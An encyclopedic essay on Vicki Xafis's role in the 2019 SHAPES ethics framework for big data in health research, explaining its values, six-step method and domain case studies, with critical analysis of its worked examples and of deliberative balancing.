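# Vicki Xafis and the SHAPES special issue on the ethics of big data in health

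## The Singapore project, the special issue and Vicki Xafis's part in it

The Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research (the Framework) is a guide for people who decide what may be done with large collections of health data, including researchers, ethics committee members, policymakers, and data controllers, who are legally responsible for keeping personal data safe. Twelve scholars of ethics, law, medicine and social science published it in the *Asian Bioethics Review* in October 2019, with the bioethicist Vicki Xafis as first author. It sets out 16 values, six steps for weighing them, and three broader background concerns: respect for persons, public acceptance and vulnerability. Six companion papers apply it to particular fields.

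The project came out of SHAPES (Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore), a programme of the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore. The health ministry's National Medical Research Council funded it. According to SHAPES's overview booklet, *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* (2021), the grant was meant to build up bioethics in Singapore and give policymakers, government agencies and clinician-scientists expert support.

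SHAPES held an invitation-only symposium on big data on 5 and 6 March 2018, and a working group met over the next three days, according to the event list in SHAPES's *Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore*. The group's members came from Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *Ethics in the Era of Big Data*, Schaefer (2019) traced the group back to the symposium and to a complaint raised throughout it that the usual ways of handling consent and anonymity were inadequate for this kind of research. The group's two chairs, Laurie and Tai (2019), wrote in *Delivering a Practical Framework for Ethical Decision-Making Involving Big Data in Health* that the group was needed because, after decades of writing about big data, there was little practical guidance for people who had to make decisions.

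"Big data" has no agreed definition. In *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) use the three features that every account shares instead of proposing a new definition. Volume is the number of people in a dataset and the amount of detail about each. Variety covers both the form of the data (tables, free text, images, audio) and its origin, which can be a laboratory, a website or users. Velocity is the speed at which people can transmit and analyse the data. Longer lists include up to seven features, each beginning with V.

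### Two protections under strain

Research on people's health data has leaned on two protections: take the names off, and ask permission. Big data weakens both.

Someone who holds other information can often work out whom a record describes even after the names have been removed. This is called re-identification. Removing names once seemed enough to prevent it, and many legal systems still draw a sharp line between identifiable and anonymised data. Xafis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disclosure that can lead to re-identification.

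- Identity disclosure: somebody matches a record to a person. Suppose a hospital releases its admissions without names, and only one row describes a 93-year-old woman from a certain village who came in on Christmas Eve. Her neighbours know who that is, and now they know her diagnosis.
- Attribute disclosure: somebody learns that a person belongs to a group, and membership alone gives the secret away. An employer who discovers that an employee is in a cancer registry has no need to find the right row.
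- Inferential disclosure: the released data support a confident guess about a person. If nearly every man over 60 who worked at one factory turns out to have the same lung disease, an insurer can draw its own conclusion about the next one who applies for a policy.

One technical defence is a privacy model, which sets conditions that a dataset must meet before release so that the risk of disclosure stays below a level its keepers consider acceptable. But specialists designed these models for static datasets, and if two datasets that each met the conditions are merged, the guarantee may not hold for the result. Only withholding the data removes the risk completely.

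Consent has a different weakness. People consent to risks that have been explained to them, and nobody can explain the risks of a use that nobody has thought of yet. Years later, data from a clinic may be joined to other records and passed to researchers who have no connection to the clinic. Researchers can sometimes ask for consent again, but with very large numbers of people this can take more money and time than they have. Xafis and colleagues conclude that people need another kind of protection where consent is inadequate, but not that consent is obsolete.

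The Framework introduces social licence, meaning the positive expectations of a public that regards an activity as legitimate. Social licence is separate from both legality and consent. The British care.data project, a plan for wider use of patient records, met widespread public rejection in 2014, and the Framework points out that a sound legal basis does not save a programme whose organisers have failed to inform and consult people. Data holders should not assume that the public would object to every use without consent, or that signed consent forms guarantee public support. Data holders can find out what the public thinks through focus groups, citizens' juries or surveys.

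### What 26 parents thought about consent

Xafis had already done some of this asking during doctoral research in South Australia. The Framework cites a study from that research, *The acceptability of conducting data linkage research without obtaining consent* (Xafis, 2015), to support its claim that social licence depends on context. Data linkage means joining records about the same person from different collections, such as hospital files and a register of deaths. In the best practice that Xafis described to participants, a separate organisation joins the records and removes the identifying details, and the researchers see only the result.

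The participants were 20 women and six men, aged 24 to 41, all parents from an earlier trial about linking children's vaccination records. Xafis interviewed each of them at home for 45 to 90 minutes, explained linkage with a diagram, and then put four imaginary projects to them. This is where they ended up:

| Imaginary project | Ask for consent | No consent needed | Notify people only |
|---|---|---|---|
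| Lung cancer and living near busy roads | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Ambulance response times and survival after cardiac arrest | 5 | 19 | 2 |
| Mental health records and police incidents | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| Work-stress claims and employment records, linked by the researchers themselves | 18 | 3 | 5 |

Xafis had expected most people to insist on consent, but in the first three projects most did not. Many reasoned that once names were removed, the data was "just information". In the last project, where researchers would handle identifiable records, most did insist on consent, and some worried that someone they knew on the team might read their records.

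Participants also often changed their minds during the interviews. In the first project, 11 of the 26 wanted consent at first but ended up thinking it unnecessary. Xafis interpreted this as people letting go of an automatic answer once they understood the safeguards. That may be right, but the questioning was one-sided. When participants asked for consent, the interviewer pointed out that seeking it takes time and money and can reduce participation, and also raised the security of the data. Xafis describes no similar challenges to those who thought consent unnecessary. The best evidence against this worry is the fourth project, where the group came to demand consent, which seems unlikely if they only wanted to please the interviewer. But that project changed both the type of data and the people linking it, and Xafis acknowledges that the study could not show which change caused the unease.

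The result also depends heavily on what participants had heard. In an Australian survey by King and colleagues, 92% of respondents wanted consent for any use of their health information beyond treatment. Xafis's explanation for the gap is that those respondents knew de-identified data could be traced back to them, whereas the 26 parents had heard that the process and the rules did not permit it. Four years later, Xafis and her co-authors argued in the Framework that no one can rule out re-identification. They cite the study of the parents as evidence that acceptance shifts with the circumstances, and it is good evidence for that. It is much weaker evidence that people who knew about the remaining risk would still consider consent unnecessary.

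### How the group worked

At a full-day meeting, the working group listed more values than it needed. Members then merged duplicates, dropped values with too little relevance to big data, and sorted the rest into those that concern the outcome of a decision and those that concern how people reach it.

The working group first received outside comments at a SHAPES conference on 30 November and 1 December 2018, attended by experts, clinician-researchers and government officials. After each field was presented and discussed, the organisers asked everyone to write down which issues the group should cover, and the authors worked the answers into their drafts. Seven reviewers from Argentina, Australia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States then read the revised texts. One was Florencia Luna, whose account of vulnerability the Framework draws on. All seven held university or research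 posts. None belonged to the working group, but two worked in the same institutes as the chairs, one in Edinburgh and one in Singapore.

The papers appeared in September and October 2019 as volume 11, number 3 of the journal. After Laurie and Tai's editorial and the Framework itself come the six domain papers, each of which takes one field and works through a case:

- Vicki Xafis and Markus Labude on data repositories: may a researcher upload patients' data to an online archive?
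- Owen Schaefer, E Shyong Tai and Shirley Sun on precision medicine, which tailors care to a person's genes and circumstances: should a hospital open its patients' genome sequences to other researchers?
- Wendy Lipworth on real-world data, meaning data from outside conventional trials: how should an ethics committee handle a drug company that wants to study its own product in patient records?
- Tamra Lysaght, Hannah Yeefen Lim, Vicki Xafis and Ngiam Kee Yuan on AI in healthcare: should an intensive care unit adopt software that predicts who will survive?
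- Angela Ballantyne and Cameron Stewart on public-private partnerships: was Britain's health service a responsible keeper of the 1.6 million records it gave to Google DeepMind?
- Graeme Laurie on data that crosses sectors: how far should a charity go in combining home-monitoring data with social care records?

No domain paper deals with public health, although the authors explicitly include it in their definition of health, so someone running disease surveillance will find no worked case to follow. The closest material is in the journal's previous issue, from June 2019, which readers can easily confuse with this one. That issue had a smaller special section on big data, with an editorial by Schaefer and three papers by people who had attended the March 2018 symposium. One paper is about surveillance of communicable disease, and the others discuss consent in Malaysian biobanks and the frustrations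 of bioinformaticians who want access to patient data. None of the three applies the Framework, which was still unfinished.

### What Xafis did

Xafis was the first and corresponding author of the Framework, the lead author of the repositories paper and the third of four authors on the AI paper. In November 2019 Xafis presented the project at a bioethics conference for Australia and New Zealand. Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues wrote the abstract, *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*. The group's chairs, Tai (a Singapore endocrinologist) and Laurie (from Edinburgh's law school), signed the editorial on its behalf.

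Xafis also held a senior post at SHAPES, which convened the working group. In a speaker's biography for the conference, the Australasian Association of Bioethics & Health Law described Xafis as a senior research fellow and the programme leader of SHAPES, with a background in bioethics, linguistics and education. There is no good evidence that Xafis held the title of editor of the special issue or coordinator of the working group.

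### The public consultation

Engagement is one of the Framework's 16 values. Its definition requires that stakeholders' views have influenced the activity in some way, so just giving them information is not enough. How well did the group meet its own standard?

Schaefer, Labude and Xafis wrote in a university newsletter piece, *What's the Big Deal About Big Data*, that the working group would present a draft "for public consultation by March 2019". There is no sign that this happened. The Framework's account of its feedback covers only the conference and the seven reviewers. In the booklet, SHAPES thanks conference participants, experts and peer reviewers. The only 2019 events on the programme's list concern gene modification. A small or informal consultation could have left no record, but a proper one usually leaves some. When Singapore's Bioethics Advisory Committee sought views on a similar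 subject in *Public Consultation on Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Human Biomedical Research* (2023), it issued a paper and a response form and set a deadline. SHAPES scheduled workshops on applying the finished Framework for April and June 2020, according to its *Newsletter Jan Feb 2020* (2020), and held two online in January 2021, with Xafis among the facilitators.

The group consulted professionals, whose comments changed the drafts, but not the people whose data is at stake. This can fairly be defended, since the Framework is mainly for professionals and the definition of engagement concerns projects that use data, not the writing of guidance. But the group also offers the Framework to patients, research participants and lay people, and insists that real engagement with the public belongs at the outset of a new programme. By that standard, it should have consulted the public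 too.

Between May and July 2019, while the Framework was nearing completion, a team that included Xafis and four other members of the working group ran seven focus groups with 62 Singaporeans. Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues (2020) report in *Who is watching the watchdog?* that participants supported sharing de-identified data for precision medicine if the research was worthwhile and the security sound, though they did not expect perfect safety. Many mentioned two recent Singapore breaches without prompting, one involving SingHealth patient records and the other a registry of people with HIV. Some wanted an independent body to oversee data sharing, including the government's part in it. The focus groups were not about the Framework, and the findings came out a year after it, so they cannot replace the missing public consultation, but they suggest what participants in one might have raised.

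A household survey of 1,000 residents followed, again with Xafis as a co-author. In *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine*, Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues (2021) asked respondents to choose between data-sharing arrangements that differed in four respects, and calculated how much each affected their choices. The identity of the user accounted for 39.5%, the purpose for 28.5%, the sensitivity of the data for 19.5%, and the form of consent for 12.6%. For health research with de-identified data, the researchers predicted from their model that 76% to 88% of people would accept a government agency as the user, but only 14% to 27% would accept a private insurer, depending on the terms. Although consent had the least influence overall, 36% of respondents would not share even de-identified data unless researchers asked their permission for each study, and most of those said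 they wanted control at all times.

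## The values and the six steps, worked through on one researcher's data

Nine of the Framework's 16 values are substantive (about the outcome of a decision) and seven are procedural (about how people reach it). The table shortens the SHAPES working group's definitions. The group wanted wording that non-experts could follow and did not try to settle old debates about what justice or privacy means.

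| Kind | Value | Short definition |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Harm minimisation | Making real or perceived harm to people less likely, including harm to their finances, feelings or reputation |
| Substantive | Integrity | Acting in line with personal values and accepted scientific and professional ones |
| Substantive | Justice | Treating individuals and groups fairly and with respect, and sharing benefits and burdens fairly |
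| Substantive | Liberty/autonomy | Freedom from coercion, and the capacity of a person or group to decide for itself |
| Substantive | Privacy | Control over access to information about people, by themselves or by a custodian acting in their interests |
| Substantive | Proportionality | Using means that are necessary and appropriate to the end |
| Substantive | Public benefit | The overall good that society receives from a project, including how it is spread |
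| Substantive | Solidarity | Sharing costs and benefits with people recognised as alike in some morally relevant way |
| Substantive | Stewardship | Taking care of data while also actively promoting its usefulness |
| Procedural | Accountability | Letting others scrutinise decisions, and answering for the consequences |
| Procedural | Consistency | Applying the same standards where there is no relevant difference |
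| Procedural | Engagement | Involving stakeholders so that their views influence the activity |
| Procedural | Reasonableness | Appealing to reasons and values that people widely recognise as relevant and fair |
| Procedural | Reflexivity | Examining the limits of the evidence and one's own interests and biases, and responding to them |
| Procedural | Transparency | Openness to public scrutiny |
| Procedural | Trustworthiness | Deserving trust, whether as a person, an institution, a dataset or a system |

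The framework includes procedural values because reasonable people will disagree about the substantive ones. People who disagree about which patients should get scarce treatment first may still agree on a fair way to decide.

All 16 values start with equal weight, and users may add others. To settle a question, users have to argue that one value matters more than another in that case, rather than count how many values support each option.

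Informed consent is covered mainly under autonomy and is not listed as a separate value. Under the definition of privacy, a custodian such as a hospital may control access on patients' behalf, so it can protect their privacy without asking for their consent.

### The concerns in the background

Three broader concerns help users notice which values are at stake. The working group left respect for persons off the list of values because it underlies so many of the others. The group chose a broad version of respect that also fits cultures where individual autonomy matters less. Respect is an attitude towards people, and with big data it shows mostly in telling them what happens to their data and listening to what they think about it. Social licence also depends heavily on this communication.

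The group discusses vulnerability and power at the greatest length. Vulnerability here means a higher risk of systemic disadvantage, or a reduced chance to flourish, because of someone's physical, psychological or social circumstances. Following the philosopher Florencia Luna, the group treats it as a feature of situations, not as a permanent label on certain people. For example, everyone in a database is vulnerable to a breach, but good security makes them less so.

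Attempts to protect people can harm them. Researchers long excluded pregnant women from drug trials to protect them and the fetus, so too few medicines have been properly tested for use in pregnancy. People can also be harmed as members of a group. If researchers link a gene to an illness, insurance may become more expensive for everyone who carries the gene, including those who never fall ill. One remedy is co-governance, which gives everyone with a stake a say in how data is collected and shared. The working group admits that this may remain an ideal, because members of a group disagree and it is often unclear who can speak for them.

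### The six steps

1. State the ethical issue.
2. Identify the relevant values, both substantive and procedural.
3. List the possible actions, taking account of law and policy.
4. Weigh the options in the light of the values and the context.
5. Choose the option with the strongest ethical case, and examine how your own position and interests influenced the choice.
6. Communicate the decision openly to all stakeholders.

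Users will often go back and forth among the first three steps, because considering a possible solution tends to reveal values they had missed. The working group considers the fourth step the hardest. It calls the method deliberative balancing, which means giving reasons why one value should outweigh another in a particular case.

### Dr A's problem

*Openness in Big Data and Data Repositories* (Xafis and Labude 2019) is the only domain paper that spells out all six steps. Xafis and Labude apply them to an invented clinician-researcher, Dr A, who has finished a two-year study of drug-resistant bacteria in hospital patients. The 2,000 participants gave swabs from the nose, groin and rectum, along with information about their antibiotics, healthcare, travel, housing and occupation. They signed a form stating that their de-identified data might be "shared for research and teaching purposes".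 The ethics board that approved the study took this to mean conferences, journal papers, workshops and teaching, because the university did not yet require anyone to deposit data. Now the journal where Dr A hopes to publish requires him to put the data in an online repository, and his funder strongly encourages it. He has to decide whether he should.

In step 1, Xafis and Labude describe conflicting demands on Dr A and doubts about what the participants agreed to. The participants expected anonymity, which nobody can guarantee, and may never have imagined other researchers using their records for unrelated studies.

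In step 2 they select seven values. Autonomy and privacy favour caution. Public benefit favours sharing, since others could check the findings and study new questions without swabbing more patients. Transparency is a problem because nobody clearly told the participants about repositories. Trustworthiness is a problem because depositing the data unexpectedly could damage participants' trust in researchers. Justice and accountability give reasons both for sharing and for caution. For instance, accountability requires Dr A to let other scientists check his results, but also to keep the assurances he gave his participants.

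Much depends on who would be able to see the data. Definitions vary between repositories, but Xafis and Labude describe a spectrum with three levels:

- Open access: anyone can use the data, with almost no conditions.
- Restricted access: users need some form of clearance first. This level can include individual participant data, which has a separate record for each person, if participants have not agreed to open sharing but the risk of re-identification is low.
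- Controlled access: this is for data with a higher risk of re-identification that nobody has consented to share openly. A data access committee usually decides who may use it.

Security measures make harm less likely. Consent does nothing to reduce the risk, but it lets people decide whether to take it.

Steps 3 and 4 produce five options and the arguments about each:

| Option | For | Against |
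|---|---|---|
| Open sharing of individual records | Greatest public benefit; anyone can check and reuse the data | Anyone can try to re-identify people; participants did not expect it; trust in research could suffer |
| Sharing case by case, through Dr A | Dr A can check who is asking and set conditions | Others cannot find the data; long-term preservation is uncertain; Dr A has more work and may treat requests differently |
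| Restricted access in a repository | Others can find and reuse the data; the repository screens users | Participants have not heard about it |
| Aggregate data only (totals and averages) | Strongest protection; matches what participants expected | Others cannot fully reproduce the results; less use for new research; the journal would probably refuse |
| Re-contacting the participants | Shows respect and openness | May cost too much; some people may be unreachable; refusals would leave the dataset incomplete |

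Case-by-case sharing is probably closest to what researchers already do. In *Investigating the practices and preferences of health scholars in sharing open research*, Wibowo and Mon (2025) surveyed 362 health scholars at US universities and found that they shared data mainly with colleagues in their own institution or project, and less often through repositories. Only 3.1% of the people they approached gave usable answers, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this is. In any case, data that only Dr A's contacts know about will do little for the wider public.

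Xafis and Labude choose restricted access. This keeps individual records available for checking and reuse, which aggregate data would not, and excludes the casual or malicious users whom open sharing would let in. Dr A should look for a well-run repository that lets researchers set the level of access. The repository should check users' affiliations and qualifications, and make them promise not to pass the data on or try to identify anyone.

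### Gaps in the worked case

The answer is sensible, but the reasoning behind it has gaps. The criticisms below come from comparing the worked case with the Framework's own values and steps, not from published reviews.

Xafis and Labude reject re-contacting participants as impracticable without working out what it would cost. If a letter costs two dollars, writing to everyone would cost 4,000 dollars plus staff time. Dr A could at least ask the funder to pay, since it wants the data deposited. They add that some people may have moved since the study began two years ago, but unless Dr A recruited everyone at the start, many participants joined more recently. They also count possible refusals as a drawback because the journal would not want an incomplete dataset, but if autonomy is one of the values at stake, the chance that people will refuse is the reason to ask them.

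An opt-out notice would avoid much of the difficulty, but Xafis and Labude do not consider one. Dr A could write to the participants, explain the planned deposit and remove the records of anyone who objected by a certain date. Those who did not reply would stay in, so the dataset would probably remain nearly complete. This is weaker than consent, since people who do not reply may never have received the letter, but it is better than telling nobody.

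The missing option matters for the argument as well as for the participants. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work on reasoning from several principles, allows one principle to override another only if, among other conditions, no morally preferable alternative exists and the infringement is the least possible. Tomlinson points out in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress* that such conditions come before any weighing, because they only establish whether the principles really conflict. By that test, Dr A cannot yet say that autonomy must give way to public benefit, because restricted access with a notice would infringe autonomy less than restricted access without one.

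Xafis and Labude also apply one argument unevenly. They suggest that open sharing may harm participants even if they never find out about it, because using their data against their expectations fails to respect them. Participants did not expect a restricted deposit either, but Xafis and Labude mention only its extra protection.

The level of access needs more thought too. They define restricted access as suitable for data with a low risk of re-identification. They describe re-identification as unlikely here, but they also warn that anonymity may be impossible with such detailed records. Somebody who knows a patient's job, recent travel and hospital history might well find that patient's record. A nurse whom colleagues identified as a carrier of resistant bacteria could have trouble at work. Users of the Framework are supposed to look for this kind of vulnerability, but it is missing from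 the worked case. Dr A should get a specialist to assess the risk first. If the risk is high, he needs controlled access, which is not among the five options.

The second half of step 5, examining one's own interests, is missing. Dr A wants to publish in a good journal, and the journal's likely refusal counts against both aggregate data and re-contact. Xafis and Labude treat publication as a duty, and it partly is, but it also helps Dr A's career. He could start by asking the editor whether the journal makes exceptions for studies whose consent forms did not provide for depositing data.

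Finally, step 6 is to tell all stakeholders, but Dr A tells only the ethics board and the funder, not the participants. He might also mention the repository on his university web page to help other researchers find the data. The board approved the study on a much narrower understanding of "shared", but he tells it only which repository he has chosen. He should ask for its approval before he deposits anything.

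### No rule for ranking the values

Suppose a second researcher takes the same case through the same steps and concludes that the participants' trust matters most. She deposits only aggregate data, accepts a less prestigious journal and explains her reasons to everyone. Nothing in the Framework shows that either she or Dr A has made a mistake. The working group acknowledges that it offers no guidance on which values should take priority. For someone who needs a decision, this is the most serious objection to the approach.

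The group took the idea of deliberative balancing from DeMarco and Ford's *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006). DeMarco and Ford contrast it with intuitive balancing, where people judge one value weightier without giving reasons. They defend balancing against two rival methods. One is casuistry, which means finding settled cases on each side and following whichever is closer to the case at hand. They object that the differences between cases are often what matters, and that the conclusion depends on the reasons for calling one case closer.

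The other rival is specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson developed. It means making a general norm more detailed until the conflict disappears. For example, "respect parents' decisions about treatment" might become "respect parents' decisions about treatment unless they amount to neglect". For Dr A, a specified rule might be that researchers may deposit de-identified records if the consent form allowed sharing for research and only vetted researchers get access. Two researchers applying that rule would probably reach the same answer quickly.

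DeMarco and Ford worry that such a rule hides the reasons behind it. A later user might not realise that this one depends on a low risk of re-identification, and might apply it to data where the risk is high. They also doubt that anyone could write, agree on and learn enough rules to cover real cases. They concede that balancing does not always lead to the right decision, but they say its advantage is that people who disagree can see what the decision was based on.

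That advantage disappears if the reasons are missing, and Tomlinson argues that even Beauchamp and Childress leave them out. In one of their examples, a doctor breaks a promise to take her son to the library because a patient may die without her. The emergency justifies breaking the promise only if saving a life matters more than keeping a promise, and they give no reason why it does. Nobody objects, because everybody agrees that it does. But in a controversial case, people disagree about which obligation matters more.

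The same gap appears in Dr A's case. Xafis and Labude list the good and bad points of each option and look for the one that best satisfies the most central values. They never explain why public benefit should be more central than the participants' chance to decide for themselves. That part of the decision is closer to what DeMarco and Ford define as intuitive balancing.

In reply to the demand for a ranking, the working group argues that the theories that might supply one, such as a utilitarian, libertarian or human rights theory, are contentious. People who reject a theory would have no reason to accept a decision based on it, but values that many theories share give them a common language. Laurie and Tai add that there can be more than one "right" approach, and that the purpose is to reach a decision people can justify.

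This is a good answer to anyone who wants a formula, since a formula would only move the disagreement to the choice of theory. It is less convincing against *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020), an article on Beauchamp and Childress that argues nobody can weigh principles without some theory of what is good and bad for people. If so, a committee that tries to avoid theory still relies on one without stating it.

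After years of work on frameworks for public health, Degeling, Williams and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Why ethical frameworks fail to deliver in a pandemic* (2023). They argue that lists of values alone can justify a range of conclusions, and that without specific guidance people tend to favour the values familiar in their culture. They are writing about emergencies in which the facts change quickly, and do not discuss the SHAPES Framework. Dr A has more time, and he has six steps as well as a list. But the steps give little help with weighing the values against each other, and the value familiar to researchers may well be the benefit of sharing data.

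Users can reduce this problem without adopting a ranking. In *The practice of balancing in clinical ethics case consultation* (2019), McDougall, Shadbolt and Gillam describe a similar gap in their own work as hospital ethicists. They had advised on experimental surgery to preserve the fertility of young girls with cancer. They supported offering it to a three-year-old who needed an anaesthetic anyway, but advised against it for a six-year-old who would have needed an extra operation and was prone to bleeding. Both times they decided "on balance", and afterwards they could not explain exactly how they had weighed the benefits and burdens to reach their recommendation.

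They now suggest that each member of a group score every consideration out of ten, only to find out where people disagree. The group should then clarify the concepts and facts, and compare the considerations two at a time so that it can state which matters more and why. In Dr A's case, the group might compare keeping to what participants expected with letting others check the individual records. A supporter of the deposit might write that checking matters more because hospitals will act on the findings, and an undetected error could harm patients. An opponent could reply that an independent auditor could check the records without any deposit. They may still disagree about whether an audit would be enough.

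No published study appears to compare the answers of separate groups that used the Framework on the same case. Lysaght, Chan and colleagues (2023) came nearest in *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data*. They asked a Singapore panel of 28 people, including researchers, regulators, data custodians, clinicians and patient advocates, to turn the 16 values into a code for research on digital health technology. After interviews and a survey, 20 members attended a workshop in October 2022, where they kept 14 of the values. They dropped reasonableness because it added nothing distinct, and privacy because they thought autonomy and harm minimisation already covered it. They also renamed justice "Fairness and Equality".

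The panel kept most of the list, but this was hardly an independent test. Lysaght had belonged to the working group, the panel started from the group's list, and only one of the five patient advocates came to the workshop. The panel's stated reason for removing privacy was overlap, but the researchers present the removal as consistent with Singaporean norms. The panel wrote a statement for each value separately and did not have to choose between values, so the study cannot show whether careful users would agree on such choices.

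Lysaght and colleagues went on to propose minimum standards, which settle part of the weighing in advance, much as specification does. Highly sensitive identifiable data would require explicit informed consent. De-identified data that could become sensitive if re-identified or linked would require broad consent and an ethics board's approval. For aggregated, non-sensitive data, the board could waive consent where the law allows. Dr A's records probably belong in the middle group. If so, he would need the board's approval before depositing them, and the board would have to decide whether a form that mentions "research and teaching purposes" counts as broad consent.

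## Deciding who may use patient data: researchers, companies and other sectors

Dr A's decision involved one dataset with 2,000 participants. Hospitals, ethics committees and charities make similar decisions about far more people, often when someone involved stands to gain from the data. Four of the domain papers cover such cases, and all apply the six steps less strictly than Xafis and Labude did.

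### A hospital's genomes

Schaefer, Tai and Sun (2019), in *Precision Medicine and Big Data*, imagine a large hospital that plans to sequence its patients' whole genomes as part of ordinary care. The administrators also want to put the sequences in a database for researchers at other institutions, including some abroad. This would support research and raise the hospital's reputation. The administrators must first decide whether sharing the sequences is ethical.

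The case uses six values. Public benefit favours sharing, because many important genetic variants are rare and researchers need very large datasets to detect their effects. Harm minimisation counts against sharing, because a breach could expose patients. Justice concerns who gains from sharing. Many people's genetic and clinical data went into developing PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of cholesterol drugs, but a year's treatment cost 5,000 to 14,000 US dollars in 2019 and many insurers refused to pay. The other three values are engagement, transparency and reflexivity. Patients could give only broad consent, so Schaefer and colleagues suggest that the hospital also publish a running list of who is using the data and why.

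They consider two options: sharing nothing, or sharing with certain researchers. The second covers many different policies. The hospital would still have to decide whether to release whole genomes or parts of them, whether to link them to medical outcomes, and whether companies could apply. Schaefer and colleagues leave these questions open and do not formally choose either option. Instead they show what an argument for sharing could look like:

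- Nobody can guarantee anonymity, but good security and firm rules against re-identification make the risk manageable.
- Even after a breach, serious discrimination is unlikely, because probably only experts in genetics could make sense of the data.
- The known cases of genetic discrimination began with patients disclosing their results, not with insurers finding them in leaked data.
- The hospital can reduce harm to groups by withholding racial and ethnic details.
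- The benefits are uncertain, but even modest benefits can justify such small risks.

They add that the argument needs evidence, and that breaches could do more damage as genetic analysis gets easier.

Some of that evidence came four years later, in 2023, when a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to break into 23andMe, which sells DNA tests to the public. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into data breach at 23andMe* (2025), the hacker entered more than 18,000 accounts over five months. Customers could choose to share details with their genetic relatives, so those accounts exposed details of almost 7 million people, roughly 380 for each account.

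The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, fined 23andMe after a hacker gained access to customers' data. The ICO's *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025) lists ethnicity, family trees and health reports among the information at risk, which a hacker could understand without being a geneticist. CP24's *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed to protect user* (2025) reports that the attack appeared to target customers of Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry. The Forward's *23andMe agrees to $30M settlement over data breach* reports that a link appeared online to a database labelled as the DNA data of Ashkenazi celebrities, although most of the people in it were not famous.

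So the premise about experts is wrong for data that somebody has already interpreted, and a hospital would have plenty of such data because its doctors need readable reports. The premise about ethnicity is also weak. 23andMe derived much of the exposed information from customers' DNA, so someone who received a file of whole genomes could still estimate people's ancestry even if the ethnicity column had been deleted.

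The comparison is limited because 23andMe kept names with results and let customers log in from home, while a research database could remove names and admit only approved users. The breach still shows that the hospital cannot rely on the data being hard to understand. The ICO warned that criminals could use the data for financial gain, surveillance or discrimination, but its announcement gives no example of an insurer or employer doing so, so the breach does not show that discrimination is likely after a leak.

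It also cannot assume that security will be good. Fewer than 22% of 23andMe's customers had extra login protection, which the company had left optional to avoid "friction in the user experience". In August 2023 the company dismissed a report of the theft as a hoax.

There is a separate dispute over whether insurers may use genetic information. They already charge more for age, smoking and family history, and genetic risk may seem no different. If customers know their own risks and insurers do not, people at high risk can buy more cover, which may raise premiums for everyone. On the other side, nobody chooses their genes, and fear of discrimination can put people off joining research. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had all restricted genetic discrimination by insurers by 2019, but the details vary by country, so the hospital would have to check its own law before estimating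 the risk to patients.

Schaefer and colleagues mention in passing a better option than the two they compare. The hospital could keep the data in a secure system where researchers can analyse but not download it, though this would be expensive. Genomics England, a company owned by the British government, already works this way. *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships* (Horn, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a reading library rather than a lending library. Approved researchers, including those from companies, can use de-identified genomes there for listed purposes, but some commercial sectors are excluded entirely. Horn and colleagues warn that checking what users do remains difficult and costly. A hospital that cannot afford such a system has a reason to share less data, but the cost does not justify sending out copies.

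Schaefer and colleagues leave out one part of the six steps. They use "reflexivity" mainly to mean reviewing the policy as science and law change, but in the Framework it also means examining one's own interests. That is relevant here because the hospital hopes that sharing data will improve its reputation.

### A drug company's offer

*Real-world Data to Generate Evidence About Healthcare Interventions* (Lipworth 2019) describes a case in which a health service's research ethics committee decides who may use patient data. A drug company wants to pay the service's clinician-researchers to study the company's hepatitis C medicine, using a system that holds more than 500,000 patient records. The public system currently pays for the medicine only for patients with advanced cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). The company wants to compare treated patients with others, and to follow untreated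 patients who are not yet ill enough to qualify. Evidence about that group could help it argue for a larger market.

Nobody would be paid personally. The money would go to academic departments for research nurses, conference travel and other expenses. Both the researchers and the company would see coded records without names.

Judging a drug from records of ordinary care is risky because doctors choose who gets it, so treated and untreated patients may differ in ways that affect the results. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, which makes the groups similar on average. Here the treated patients will mostly be sicker than the untreated ones, so a crude comparison could make a good drug look useless. If doctors also prefer to prescribe it to patients who reliably keep appointments, the drug could look better than it is. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if somebody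 recorded them, and there are often several defensible ways to adjust.

Adding more records reduces random error but does not correct a biased comparison. Large datasets also make it easy to test many associations. If researchers test 100 outcomes that a drug does not affect, using the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows how confusing the results can be. After regulators approved it, combined trial results suggested that it could reduce the blood supply to the heart. Two observational studies then found no such link, which some experts took as evidence of the limits of observational studies. Later studies of healthcare databases found a risk and, together with further trial evidence, led to restrictions in the United States and Canada and the drug's removal from the European market. Lipworth notes that experts still dispute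 the evidence. When honest researchers can reach opposite conclusions from different records, a sponsor that prefers one conclusion can influence the result without falsifying anything.

The committee chooses two substantive values, integrity and public benefit, and three procedural ones: reflexivity, transparency and accountability. It considers approving the study as requested, refusing any study with industry involvement, or approving it with conditions. It takes the third course and sets 11 conditions, which fall into groups according to what they prevent:

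| Danger | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable or selected records | Experts check that the records are good enough for the study; the study includes all relevant records |
| Outcomes that flatter the drug | Researchers use agreed, objective measures; they choose outcomes that matter to patients; they change outcomes only for strong reasons and tell the committee; they register the study and its detailed protocol before starting |
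| Slanted analysis | Independent researchers without industry funding check the collection, analysis and interpretation; the team shares de-identified data publicly or makes a strong case for not doing so |
| Buried results | The team puts all results in a registry and submits them for publication, whether or not they favour the drug |
| Hidden funding | The team tells patients and readers who paid |
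| Broken promises | Independent auditors check that the team keeps to all the other conditions |

This is the most useful outcome in the four papers because another committee could adopt most of the list immediately. The early registration matters most because, once the protocol is public, readers can see whether the researchers changed their main outcome after looking at the results.

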